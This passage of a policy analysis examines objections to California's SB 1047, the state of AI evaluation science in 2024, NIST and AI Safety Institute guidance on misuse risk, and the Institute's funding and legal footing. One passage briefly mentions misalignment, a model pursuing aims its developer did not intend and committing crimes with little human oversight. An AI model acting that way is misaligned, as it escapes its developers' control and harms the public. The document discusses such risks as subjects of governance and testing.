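He argued more broadly that the bill's framework could "robustly evolve over time" because it referred to NIST and to industry practice in general terms. Naming bodies rather than particular documents has a real advantage, since developers would have had to consider new guidance without another vote by the legislature. He also warned that waiting for standards to become "completely clear" would mean never legislating. But Lofgren had asked for evaluations that would let a developer reach a confident answer, not for complete clarity.

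In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi wrote that the eight House Democrats had repeated the claim about NIST in their letter of 15 August. Gandhi was vice president of political affairs at Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, and he replied to the members the following week. He called the claim false because the bill imposed no such requirement and NIST had released guidance in July.

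Gandhi was right that the bill did not require developers to follow NIST guidance, and the members were wrong. The August text contained no such requirement, and very probably neither did the July text, which was current when the members wrote. But Gandhi made the federal guidance sound more finished than it was by leaving out that the most relevant federal document from July was a draft, which Wiener had acknowledged days earlier.

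Lofgren may have relied on an older draft of the bill, or on criticism of an older draft, such as the business coalition's letter of 8 May. Her letter does not show where she got the claim.

### Reasonable care without an accepted test

Lofgren's better argument, in the letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published, was that developers had no standardized evaluations to rely on. This objection does not depend on the guidance clause, because developers would have had to assess the danger whether or not NIST had explained how.

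The objection was stronger against the July text than against the final one. Before August, a developer's safety and security protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill's only explanation of this phrase was that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The June draft from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also required the protocol to identify, before training, specific tests that would be "sufficient" to provide this assurance. If the science was as young as Lofgren said, an honest developer might not have been able to name any such tests.

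The August amendments changed both requirements. The developer now had to identify a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk. It no longer had to promise tests that would settle the question, so it could meet the requirement even if its results left room for doubt. It also had to record the specific tests before release instead of before training. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that testing can be iterative, so a developer may not be able to choose every test in advance.

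Courts regularly judge reasonable care without an official standard. They look at what the defendant knew or should have found out, and at common practice in the industry. Common practice doesn't settle the matter, though, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Carrying radios was not yet customary among tug owners, but the court thought the precaution was plainly worth taking.

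A court later expressed the idea as a formula in a 1947 case. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm, a careful person takes the precaution when B is less than P × L. For example, a safeguard that removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of $500 million in damage is worth up to $500,000. Courts do not usually calculate so exactly, but the formula shows why immature tests are a problem. Everyone can agree that a biological attack would be enormously harmful, but the tests should also show how much a particular model raises the probability of one, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

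Without that number, a court must look more closely at the developer's conduct. It can read internal emails and test records, hear experts from both sides, and compare the developer with its competitors. The enrolled bill's four factors support this approach, since they all concern the developer's protocol or its investigation of the risk, and none mentions NIST. Lofgren's claim that the bill based liability on "hypothetical guidance" is therefore hard to reconcile with the final text, although published guidance could have helped a court judge the quality of a protocol.

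This method has weaknesses for frontier AI. Only a handful of companies train such expensive models, so comparing them is not very informative if all of them are guessing. There were no earlier cases about similar models to show where courts would draw the line. After a catastrophe, a jury may also think the danger was more obvious than it seemed before release. The June draft would have had the Frontier Model Division propose model jury instructions for these cases, but the enrolled bill has no such provision.

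Gandhi answered the objection by noting that many leading developers had already made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models and reduce the risks. These commitments are good evidence that the developers could run some tests, but weaker evidence that they could meet a legal duty, because a voluntary promise does not require a company to prove to a court that its tests were good enough.

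### A developer with inconclusive tests

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model. Before release, the developer tests whether the model helps novices plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. Forty volunteers use the model, and another 40 use only a search engine. On a ten-point scale, the group with the model scores 0.8 points higher on average. With so few volunteers, the margin of error is about 1.1 points either way, so the model's true effect could range from lowering scores slightly to raising them by almost two points.

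The enrolled bill required the developer to assess the risk and record the test, but it did not require a conclusive result. Within 30 days of release, the developer had to send the Attorney General a statement that included the outcome of the assessment and the risk that its protocol might not be enough. The developer could have reported that the test was inconclusive, although the Attorney General might later have used that admission against it.

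The developer could next have repeated the test with four times as many volunteers, which would roughly halve the margin of error. If the difference stayed at 0.8 points, the developer would know that the model probably helps, by between about 0.25 and 1.35 points. A larger trial would cost little compared with $150 million of training, so a court might well ask why a developer had skipped it. But the trial would not show whether 0.8 points is too much. That depends on how the scores relate to success in a real laboratory, which is a scientific question, and on how much extra risk the public should bear, which is a policy question. Neither question had a settled answer in 2024.

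The developer could have reduced its legal risk by acting as though the model might be dangerous. It could have blocked detailed questions about pathogens, watched for suspicious use, or let only vetted biologists use the model's full abilities. If it had committed beforehand in its protocol to taking such measures after an inconclusive result, and then done so, it would have had a good case under the four factors. A developer that released the model without safeguards because the test was inconclusive would have had a poor case, especially if its competitors were more cautious.

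The missing science would have made the law harder to enforce as well as harder to obey. If no harm followed, the Attorney General would have had trouble winning a case against the careful developer. Without an imminent threat, the largest fines would have been unavailable, leaving a court order as the main remedy. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. An inconclusive test would be weak evidence of such a threat.

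If someone had used the model in an attack, a court would have examined each of these choices. A first violation that contributed to the attack could have cost the developer up to $15 million in fines, plus damages. The developer could have argued that it had tested carefully and acted on what it knew, which is a normal defense when the law requires reasonable care.

A separate clause might have weakened that defense. It prohibited releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it did not mention reasonable care. A court might have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at the time, in which case careful testing would have protected the developer. But if the court had looked at how dangerous the model actually was, a developer could have tested as well as anyone knew how, released the model in good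 faith, and still broken the law. The four factors would not have settled this, because the bill applied them only to reasonable care.

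## What guidance and evaluations had the federal bodies produced by September 2024?

SB 1047 left developers to work out how to test whether a model could help someone cause a critical harm, and how much help was too much. By the time Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, NIST and the Institute had published detailed advice on testing, although the most relevant document was still a draft. They had set no limit on how much help a model could give, and told each developer to choose its own.

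### The general frameworks

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework applies to all AI systems and has four parts: govern (deciding who is responsible), map (working out where risks could arise), measure, and manage.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organization will accept to reach its goals. Organizations were to follow any law or guideline that already set a limit, and otherwise to define a reasonable one themselves. NIST also acknowledged a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods", and warned that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. It added that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. This applied to both sides of the argument over SB 1047, since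 weak tests were no evidence that frontier models were safe or that they were dangerous.

In July 2024, NIST added a companion profile for generative AI, AI 600-1. It lists 12 risks and just over 200 actions that developers can take. The April draft had more than 400 actions, according to *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

One of the 12 risks is close to the subject of SB 1047. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) quoted the draft's description of it as "lowered barriers to entry or eased access to materially nefarious information" about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Wiener cited this part of the profile in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, telling Lofgren that NIST recommended thorough testing and monitoring for such capabilities. So by August 2024 a final federal document advised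 developers to test for the danger. But the profile sets no passing score and lets each organization choose the actions that suit its own goals and priorities.

### Which deadlines NIST met

Executive Order 14110 set a deadline of 26 July 2024 for most of NIST's tasks. NIST released five products that day, a rollout that Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* called "down-to-the-wire". NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* lists three as final: the generative AI profile, a companion to its framework for secure software development, and a plan for working with other countries on AI standards. NIST had published all three as drafts on 29 April.

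NIST therefore met its deadline for both companion documents. The one on secure software covers how developers build AI systems and has little to do with dangerous capabilities. For example, it recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning, which means planting false or harmful examples.

The order also required NIST to help make testing environments available. NIST released Dioptra, a free software package that measures how much an attack degrades an AI system's performance. For example, if someone poisons the training data of a self-driving car's vision system, the car might mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and Dioptra can help measure how often such errors occur. Dioptra is useful and arguably enough to meet the deadline, but it doesn't measure the risk SB 1047 addressed, which was that a model that works well could help someone do harm.

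NIST did worse on the task closest to the bill, which was to "establish" guidelines for red-teaming, especially for dual-use foundation models, by 26 July. By that date it had released the first public draft of AI 800-1, the Institute's guidelines on preventing misuse of such models, with comments open until 9 September. A draft does not really establish guidelines, so NIST only half met the deadline.

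It is harder to judge whether NIST launched its initiative on evaluating dangerous capabilities in time, because the order did not define a launch. In April, NIST started a challenge series on distinguishing human-made from AI-made content, according to its *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. That is an evaluation program, but detecting fake images has little to do with biosecurity. None of the five July products was a benchmark for biological or cyber capabilities.

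The order assigned part of this work to the Energy Department, which had 270 days to plan and begin building tools to test whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, according to the text in the Federal Register. NIST's accounts of its own progress do not cover that project. Even if the project was going well, private developers could not have used its results unless the government shared them.

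Two less relevant documents were also unfinished when SB 1047 was vetoed. A later version of the same web page, NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dates the final report on labeling and detecting AI-generated content to 20 November 2024 and still lists guidelines on a privacy technique as a December 2023 draft.

### One biological risk under the AI 800-1 draft

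The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the first draft of AI 800-1, recommends 21 practices under seven objectives. They would apply, for example, to a developer that is planning its most capable model yet and worries that the model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

To anticipate the risk of misuse, the developer writes a "threat profile" before training. It describes who might misuse the model (say, someone with a year of college biology), which capability would help them, and what harmful task they might accomplish. The developer then estimates how much the model would add to what this person could already get from a search engine or another model, and how often people might attempt such misuse.

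The developer also considers whether barriers outside the model would stop them anyway. For example, companies that make DNA to order might refuse a suspicious request. NIST had announced separate work on safety tools for synthetic biology in February 2024. The developer predicts what the new model will be able to do by comparing it with similar models that have already been tested. If the prediction is very uncertain, the developer can test the model at intervals during training.

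Practice 2.1 is for developers to "identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable". The Institute recommended a separate risk threshold for each threat profile and told developers to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but it gave no figures, formula or worked example.

A developer might expect ten serious attempts a year and think its model would raise each one's chance of success from 0.10 percent to 0.15 percent. The model would then add 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005 successful attacks a year, or about one every 200 years. If there were actually 100 attempts a year, it would add one every 20 years. The developer could follow the draft whether it accepted only the lower risk or both. It could also relax its threshold later, because the Institute listed "increases in expected benefits" as a possible reason to revise one.

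Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model where the developer couldn't monitor it. The Institute therefore recommended that, before training begins, the developer combine its estimate of the model's capabilities with the probability of theft and compare the result with its own risk threshold. If the risk is too high, the Institute recommended changing or halting development until security improves. The developer can test its security by hiring people to try to break in.

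To measure the risk, the developer can start with quick automated tests. If the results suggest that the model lacks the dangerous capability, the developer may be able to stop there. If they are inconclusive or worrying, it should move on to slower, more precise tests. It can use a safe substitute for the dangerous task, such as having volunteers plan work with a harmless microbe, if the substitute is similar enough to support a conclusion about the real task. It should also check that the test questions were not in the training data, because the model could answer those from memory.

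The developer also needs a red team to try to get past the model's safeguards. The Institute recommended using outside experts with no stake in the result for this, and told developers to compare the team's time, skills and resources with those of a real attacker. If the attacker would have more, the developer should allow for this when interpreting the results, or make the team's task easier.

To decide whether to release the model, the developer again compares the remaining risk with its threshold. It can then release the model, restrict who uses it, delay the release, or cancel it. The Institute suggested leaving a margin of safety, and a larger one if the harm would be severe or the estimate was uncertain. Both conditions apply to a biological attack, so the margin should presumably be large, but the draft contains no number for it either.

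The last two objectives cover monitoring and transparency after release. Under them, the developer watches for misuse, plans how to respond, protects employees who report problems, and lets outside researchers look for flaws without fear of being sued. It also publishes its test methods and results in as much detail as it safely can, and shares verified reports of misuse with public databases of AI incidents.

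Much of the draft resembled SB 1047's duties on planning, preventing theft, keeping records and reporting incidents, so a developer that followed it would have done much of the work the bill required. The most important difference was who decided how much risk was acceptable. The draft left that to the developer, while under the bill a court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the developer disagreed.

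The Institute told developers to consider how "legal and regulatory obligations" might inform their thresholds, much as NIST had in 2023. The call to defer was therefore partly circular, because some opponents wanted California to wait for the federal bodies before writing a law, while those bodies relied partly on the law to determine acceptable risk. A final version of the draft could have improved the tests, but NIST could not impose a limit on anyone.

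The draft also covered only deliberate misuse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, noted in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that developers would still need guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. SB 1047 covered some of these cases, because its critical harms included crimes that a model might commit with little human oversight, and the draft offered developers almost no guidance on them.

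### The consortium and the testing agreements

The Institute's consortium was more than seven months old when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In January 2025, NIST's page on its work under the order listed the November 2023 call for members but still no test or guidance from the consortium. The page was not a full record, and members may well have helped with drafts published under NIST's name.

The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were more promising. The Institute announced them on 29 August 2024, the day the California Senate gave the bill its final approval. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company that would give the Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Institute and the companies would study how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those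 risks. The Institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

Access before release mattered because NIST could not measure the most advanced models until it had them. With access, it could also try different test methods on the same model to see which gave reliable results, a normal step toward a standard.

However, the agreements gave the Institute no way to stop a release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as "non-legally binding", and the announcement mentioned no score that a model had to reach. They also covered only two companies. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported the agreements alongside the growing push for regulation, including the California bill. Opponents of the bill could fairly cite the agreements as evidence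 of federal activity, but they were weaker evidence of federal results, since the announcement reported none and the Institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, called the agreements "just the start".

### What the tests could and could not measure

The Institute's own draft is one of the best guides to the state of evaluation science in 2024 because it lists seven problems with measuring misuse risk. These problems support much of what the bill's opponents said about the science being immature.

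One difficulty in testing is elicitation, or getting a model to show the best it can do. A tester who asks simple questions for a week may miss abilities that a patient attacker would find by giving the model extra tools or training it further. In support, the Institute cited work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If the paper's claim is right, a model could legitimately pass a test in July and become dangerous in December because someone has published a better way to use it. The Institute recommended that testers make a reasonable effort to get good performance and allow for the gap between their effort and an attacker's, although there was no standard way to measure that gap.

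Tests could also overstate a model's danger. The Institute warned that cheap early benchmarks might suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests would not confirm. For example, a multiple-choice virology exam measures what a model knows, but not whether it can help a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying.

Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities would leave its link to real harm unclear. Making and using a biological weapon requires equipment, materials and a means of spreading it, and the draft says that controls on physical materials may affect the risk much more than a model does. Lofgren and Eshoo relied on a similar point when they asked for federal rules on physical tools. Realistic tests of whether volunteers could make a weapon with the model's help could settle the matter, but the Institute pointed out that they may be too dangerous or unethical to run.

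Safeguards were no easier to assess. The U.S. AI Safety Institute called the methods for evaluating them "nascent" and said there was a lack of effective techniques for judging whether safeguards were adequate in real use. This mattered for SB 1047 because a developer with a capable model would often have relied on safeguards to justify releasing it.

Some of the missing knowledge was also hard to get because details of how to make biological weapons are often secret. The Institute noted that developers might lack the experts they needed or an established way to reach them. This supports OpenAI's argument that the federal government had expertise others lacked. It also suggests that the government could have helped by giving developers access to that expertise, which would not have required California to drop its bill.

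Thresholds were the least settled part of the federal draft. The Institute cited *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues, on how to set them, but it did not adopt a number. Its examples of threat profiles came from safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company called Magic had written for themselves, so the draft referred developers back to the industry's own work on an important part of the method. Waiting a few months would probably not have given California a better federal answer.

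Other readers agreed that the draft went beyond what the science supported in places. SIIA, the software trade group, asked the Institute in its comments to acknowledge the limits on measuring misuse risk and to label a practice "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. This request is consistent with SIIA's letter to Newsom, but it also suggests that some practices in the draft were goals more than methods. The draft's publication was therefore weak evidence that the federal government had solved the problem.

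Lofgren and Eshoo complained more broadly that researchers disagreed about the scope, categories and definitions of AI safety. They cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, which they said had debunked claims about new abilities in language models. The paper argues that abilities which seem to appear suddenly as models grow may only look sudden because of how researchers score the tests. This is an odd argument for doing less testing, because dangerous abilities that grow steadily should be easier to spot in advance.

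The complaint that the science was not ready was true, because the tests were both unreliable and unstandardized. The Institute still asked developers to take "appropriate steps to address these challenges". It did not tell them to put off testing, and most of the draft is about how to test under uncertainty.

The Institute was still collecting basic information on 4 October, five days after the veto, when it published a request for information, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). The request concerned AI models built for chemistry and biology, not the general-purpose models that SB 1047 mainly targeted, but it suggests that federal work on biological risks was far from complete.

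### How long NIST's work takes

NIST's record gave California some idea of how long it might have to wait. The Risk Management Framework stems from the National AI Initiative Act, which the U.S. Code dates to 1 January 2021. NIST released the framework about two years later, in January 2023, and said it had produced it "over the past 18 months", so work began about six months after the act. During development, NIST asked the public for information, held three workshops, and collected comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

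The generative AI profile took less than nine months from executive order to final text. NIST finalized the draft in only 88 days, but it had a fixed deadline and was adding to an existing framework. The AI 800-1 draft dealt with a newer subject, and the Institute had not finished it by the deadline.

Someone trying to predict the final AI 800-1 in September 2024 could have used both examples. The comment period had closed on 9 September. If the Institute had then worked as fast as NIST did on the profile, which came out 54 days after comments closed, the final text would have appeared in early November. If the whole process had taken two years, as it did for the Risk Management Framework, it would have appeared in late 2025. SB 1047's main duties would have begun on 1 January 2025, so the guidance might have been ready for them or might have come almost a year late. (In the event, the Institute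 issued a second draft, with comments open until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.)

These are only two examples, and both concern guidance that lets organizations choose their own limits. A standard with a common test and a pass mark would probably take longer, because researchers would first have to agree on how to measure the risk. NIST had noted the lack of such agreement in January 2023, and 18 months later the Institute was still describing many of the same problems. Opponents might have been asking California to wait a few months or a year for final guidance, or to wait for a settled science of evaluation, which had no predictable date.

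### From concept to usable standard

The table ranks the federal work by how usable it was to developers when Newsom vetoed the bill. A "concept" is a plan or partnership that developers cannot yet apply. Draft and final guidance contain advice on what to do. A "working test" is a test developers can run, even if nobody has agreed on what result is acceptable. A "usable standard" specifies both the method and the result needed to pass.

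| Item | Date | Status on 29 September 2024 | What it asks of a developer | Pass mark for dangerous capabilities? | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Final, voluntary | Set up a process for managing risk and choose a risk tolerance | No | Final guidance |
| Generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | 26 July 2024 | Final, voluntary | Choose from just over 200 actions on 12 risks | No | Final guidance |
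| Secure software companion | 26 July 2024 | Final, voluntary | Build AI systems securely and check training data | No | Final guidance, on a different risk |
| Dioptra | 26 July 2024 | Available software | Measure how attacks degrade a system, if useful | No | Working test, for a different risk |
| Misuse guidelines (AI 800-1) | 26 July 2024 | First draft, comments closed | Follow 21 practices and set its own risk thresholds | No | Draft guidance |
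| Plan for global AI standards | 26 July 2024 | Final | Nothing directly | No | Concept |
| Benchmarks for dangerous capabilities | Launch due 26 July 2024 | None among NIST's July products | Nothing yet | No | Concept |
| The Institute's consortium | February 2024 | Operating, with no test on NIST's list | Contribute expertise or models, if a member | No | Concept |
| Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | 29 August 2024 | Signed, with no results announced | Give the Institute access to major new models | No | Concept |

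## Did the Institute have the authority, money and staff to finish the work?

When California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, the Institute had published a draft of its misuse guidelines but no benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. It was less than a year old, had $10 million for its first year, and had no power over AI developers. No law prevented the next president from closing it. But it had supporters in both parties and leading companies were cooperating with it, so it was not certain to fail.

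### Legal basis and powers

Biden's executive order gave the Commerce Department a list of tasks, and the department set up the Institute to help carry them out. Accounts from the time differ over which of the two created it. A release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), traced the Institute to the order, while Inside Global Tech (2024), a law firm's blog, credited the department. Because the order didn't set up the Institute directly, a president could revoke the order without closing the Institute, and a Commerce secretary could probably close or redirect the Institute while the order stood, both without a vote in Congress.

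NIST itself was more secure because Congress had founded it and the NIST Act already assigned its laboratories work on AI, including the AI Risk Management Framework. A new president could not have ended that work without Congress, but the Institute's focus on the most capable models had no such protection.

The Institute could ask a developer for a model, test it and give advice, but it had no power to make a developer hand over a model, run a particular test or delay a release. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. The executive order's rule on reporting red-team tests was compulsory, but it gave the government no power to stop a release, and a new president might revoke the order.

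### Money and staff

The Institute's supporters in Congress first asked for $10 million. Four senators from both parties did so in January 2024, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Six House members made the same request in February, and a release from the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), lists Lofgren among them. Congress provided the money for fiscal year 2024, which ended on 30 September.

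By then, two of the six House members had said that $10 million was too little, during a House Science Committee debate on 11 September over a bill to authorize the same amount for the following year. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) includes a transcript. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, said that Britain had put more than $100 million into its own institute and that Canada had pledged $50 million. She did not say how many years the money covered, so the comparison with one year of American funding is rough. Lofgren also thought Britain was spending about ten times as much, and said NIST was "already struggling with severe resource constraints".

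The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, replied that $10 million was "more than enough to do its work at the present time". He added that NIST had spent only $5 million on all its AI work that year. That figure is hard to reconcile with a $10 million appropriation for the Institute alone, unless much of the money was still unspent.

Testing a model costs far less than training one, so $10 million could pay for useful work. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, twenty would cost $6 million, leaving $4 million for computing power, outside experts and trials with volunteers. That might be enough to write guidance and test a few models. It would cover little of the work if the Institute also had to develop reliable tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own, and repeat them for each new model.

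None of the members who spoke about the Institute that day mentioned its staff size. NIST as a whole had roughly 3,400 employees, according to Fortune (2025), and its director, Laurie Locascio, told the same committee in May 2024 that NIST had frozen hiring. *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (Taylor, 2024) reported that Congress had cut NIST's budget for the year, and that the agency had taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers and cut back some programs. Lucas praised NIST's AI work at that hearing but called the agency's resources "spread exceptionally thin" and worried that its new tasks would distract it from its core programs.

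The Institute evidently hired people in 2024. In February 2025, the Trump administration planned to dismiss NIST staff who were still on probation, and Fortune predicted that the cuts would effectively end the Institute. Probation typically lasts a year, so many of the Institute's staff had probably joined after early 2024. By the summer of 2024, they would have been in their jobs for only a few months.

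The Institute might have received more money. The president's 2025 budget request proposed a large increase for NIST's AI work, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation helped lead a letter asking Congress to prioritize $47.7 million in additional funding for NIST. That was almost five times the Institute's first-year budget, though the Institute might not have received all of it.

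### NIST's buildings

NIST's laboratories were in poor condition. A 2023 report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that about two-thirds of its facilities in Maryland and Colorado failed to meet acceptable standards, according to Physics World's *From 'national treasure' to 'failing facilities'*. Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST* reported a repair backlog of $834 million and a roof leak that caused about $2.5 million in damage. *Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities* (Thomas, 2023) reported that the National Academies endorsed more than tripling the construction and maintenance budget for over a decade.

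In March 2024, the Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former NIST employees, who described black mold, repeated blackouts, floods, unreliable internet connections and minimal staff, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Lofgren told the May hearing that NIST's buildings were putting some employees "in real danger".

Much of the damage to NIST's buildings mattered more for other work than for AI, though critics often cited it as evidence that the agency could not handle AI. A leaking roof can ruin a delicate physics experiment, but someone testing a language model can use computers in another state. Bad internet connections and a shortage of staff were more relevant. The repairs also competed with AI for money in a small agency's budget.

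### The letter of December 2023

Lofgren had doubted the science of AI safety well before she wrote to Wiener. On 14 December 2023, she and Lucas wrote to Locascio about the Institute, which planned to fund outside research. Four leaders of House Science Committee subcommittees also signed the letter: Democrats Stevens and Valerie Foushee, and Republicans Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte.

The six members wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after expert criticism. They also complained of significant disagreement about the field's scope, categories and definitions, a point Lofgren and Eshoo repeated to the Speaker of California's Assembly in August. They asked NIST to award its grants transparently, hold the recipients to the usual scientific standards, and brief the committee on its plans. They did not oppose the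 Institute, and Lofgren requested funding for it two months later.

Lofgren signed this bipartisan letter, which described the field as weak, before Wiener introduced SB 1047 and before the business coalition sent its first letter about the bill. The timing is some evidence against the suspicion that she took her arguments from industry lobbyists. The letter does not show where her other objections came from, including the mistaken claim that the bill required firms to follow NIST's guidance.

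The members also wrote in the letter that NIST's work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right", and warned that developing new evaluations for successive generations of language models "could itself take years". If those evaluations had taken even two years from the date of the letter, they would have been ready in December 2025, almost a year after SB 1047's main duties were due to begin. In her August 2024 letter to Wiener, Lofgren asked for further study but did not repeat the warning about how long evaluations could take.

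Her caution was reasonable advice for a research agency. A poor test could make a dangerous model look safe, and grants for weak research would waste the Institute's small budget. But someone who thought good evaluations might take years should have expected further study of SB 1047 to take a long time too, unless the aim was to write a law that could work without those evaluations.

### Two bills to put the Institute into law

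Members of Congress knew the Institute's position was insecure and wrote two bills to establish it in law. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) on 18 April 2024 with the Republican Todd Young and others. Obernolte introduced the House counterpart, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), on 9 September, the day SB 1047 reached Newsom. Lofgren was an original co-sponsor of the House bill.

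The Senate bill would have required NIST to establish the Institute within 90 days and help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. It would also have created a testbed program, in which NIST and the Energy Department would test AI systems using the national laboratories. The version that the committee sent to the full Senate, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), would have allowed this program to use classified testbeds. The program's priorities would have included cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, much the same dangers that SB 1047 addressed.

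The House bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability to do similar work without the testbed program. Lofgren objected that the new name would cause confusion because the Biden administration was already building the AI Safety Institute, but she voted for the bill.

| | Senate bill, as amended in committee | House bill, as introduced |
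|---|---|---|
| Deadline for setting up the body | 90 days after enactment | None |
| Money | No sum for the Institute | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| Special hiring slots for technical experts | 30 until 2035, up from 15 | 15 until 2029, two years longer than before |
| New enforcement power | None | None |
| Information from companies | Voluntary; confidential material stays with the Institute | Voluntary; no government may use it to regulate the company that provided it |
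| End date | Testbed program ends after seven years | Whole section ends after six years |
| Furthest point reached | Sent to the full Senate, 18 December 2024 | Approved by committee, 11 September 2024 |

Tsalidis and Klein (2024) compared the two bills in *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. They thought a basis in law would let the AI Safety Institute take on long research projects without fear of losing its authorization halfway through. But they found 30 staff "extremely restrictive" and $10 million insufficient. They had partly misread the staff limits, because the bills' caps of 15 and 30 applied only to technical experts hired under a special power, not to the AI Safety Institute's total staff.

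Tsalidis and Klein objected more strongly to the House bill's limit on using company information. Suppose a developer gave NIST early access to a model and private data on how it was trained, and NIST found that the model gave novices serious help with a pathogen. NIST could have warned the developer but not stopped the release. Neither a federal agency nor California could have used the developer's information to regulate the developer, and they might not have been able to use NIST's findings based on it either.

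They called this limit "highly risky" and thought it would prevent regulatory action at any level of government, but that probably overstates its effect. The bill left existing reporting duties in place, so California could still have collected test records directly from developers under SB 1047. The limit also had a purpose, since companies might share less with NIST if regulators could use the information against them.

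Neither bill would have required developers to test their models or make them safe. Opening the September session, Lucas told the House committee that its nine AI bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements". This weakens the argument that California should defer to Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo had asked California to give way to federal legislative efforts, but the House bill that Lofgren co-sponsored three weeks later would not have regulated anyone. OpenAI's Kwon similarly wrote in August that Congress was considering "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models", but OpenAI's first example was S. 4178, and its other two dealt with access to research resources and AI education.

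### How the bills ended

The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 4178 on 31 July 2024, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported a voice vote and wrote that the Institute's existence beyond 2024 was "in some doubt" unless Congress acted.

Two days before the vote, a coalition had urged leaders of the Senate and House committees to give the Institute a basis in law. The coalition included more than 45 organizations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon signed, as did Encode Justice, one of SB 1047's co-sponsors. The coalition argued that the Institute's voluntary standards would make companies more confident about adopting AI, and listed NIST's lack of regulatory authority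 among its strengths. OpenAI and Meta both thought California should not pass its own law, but the letter they signed showed that the Institute still needed a basis in federal law.

The House committee quickly approved H.R. 9497, by voice vote on 11 September. In *House Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Computing Research Association warned that another bill from the same session had few working days left that year and few larger bills it could be attached to. The Association suggested the annual defense bill as the most likely route. H.R. 9497 faced the same obstacles, and anyone following Congress could have seen them before Newsom's veto.

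The House bill got no further, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*. The Senate committee formally sent its bill to the full chamber on 18 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended. Bills that have not passed by the end of a Congress expire, so both died in early January 2025. (In February 2026, Cantwell and Young were about to introduce a new version, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).)

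### Would the Institute last?

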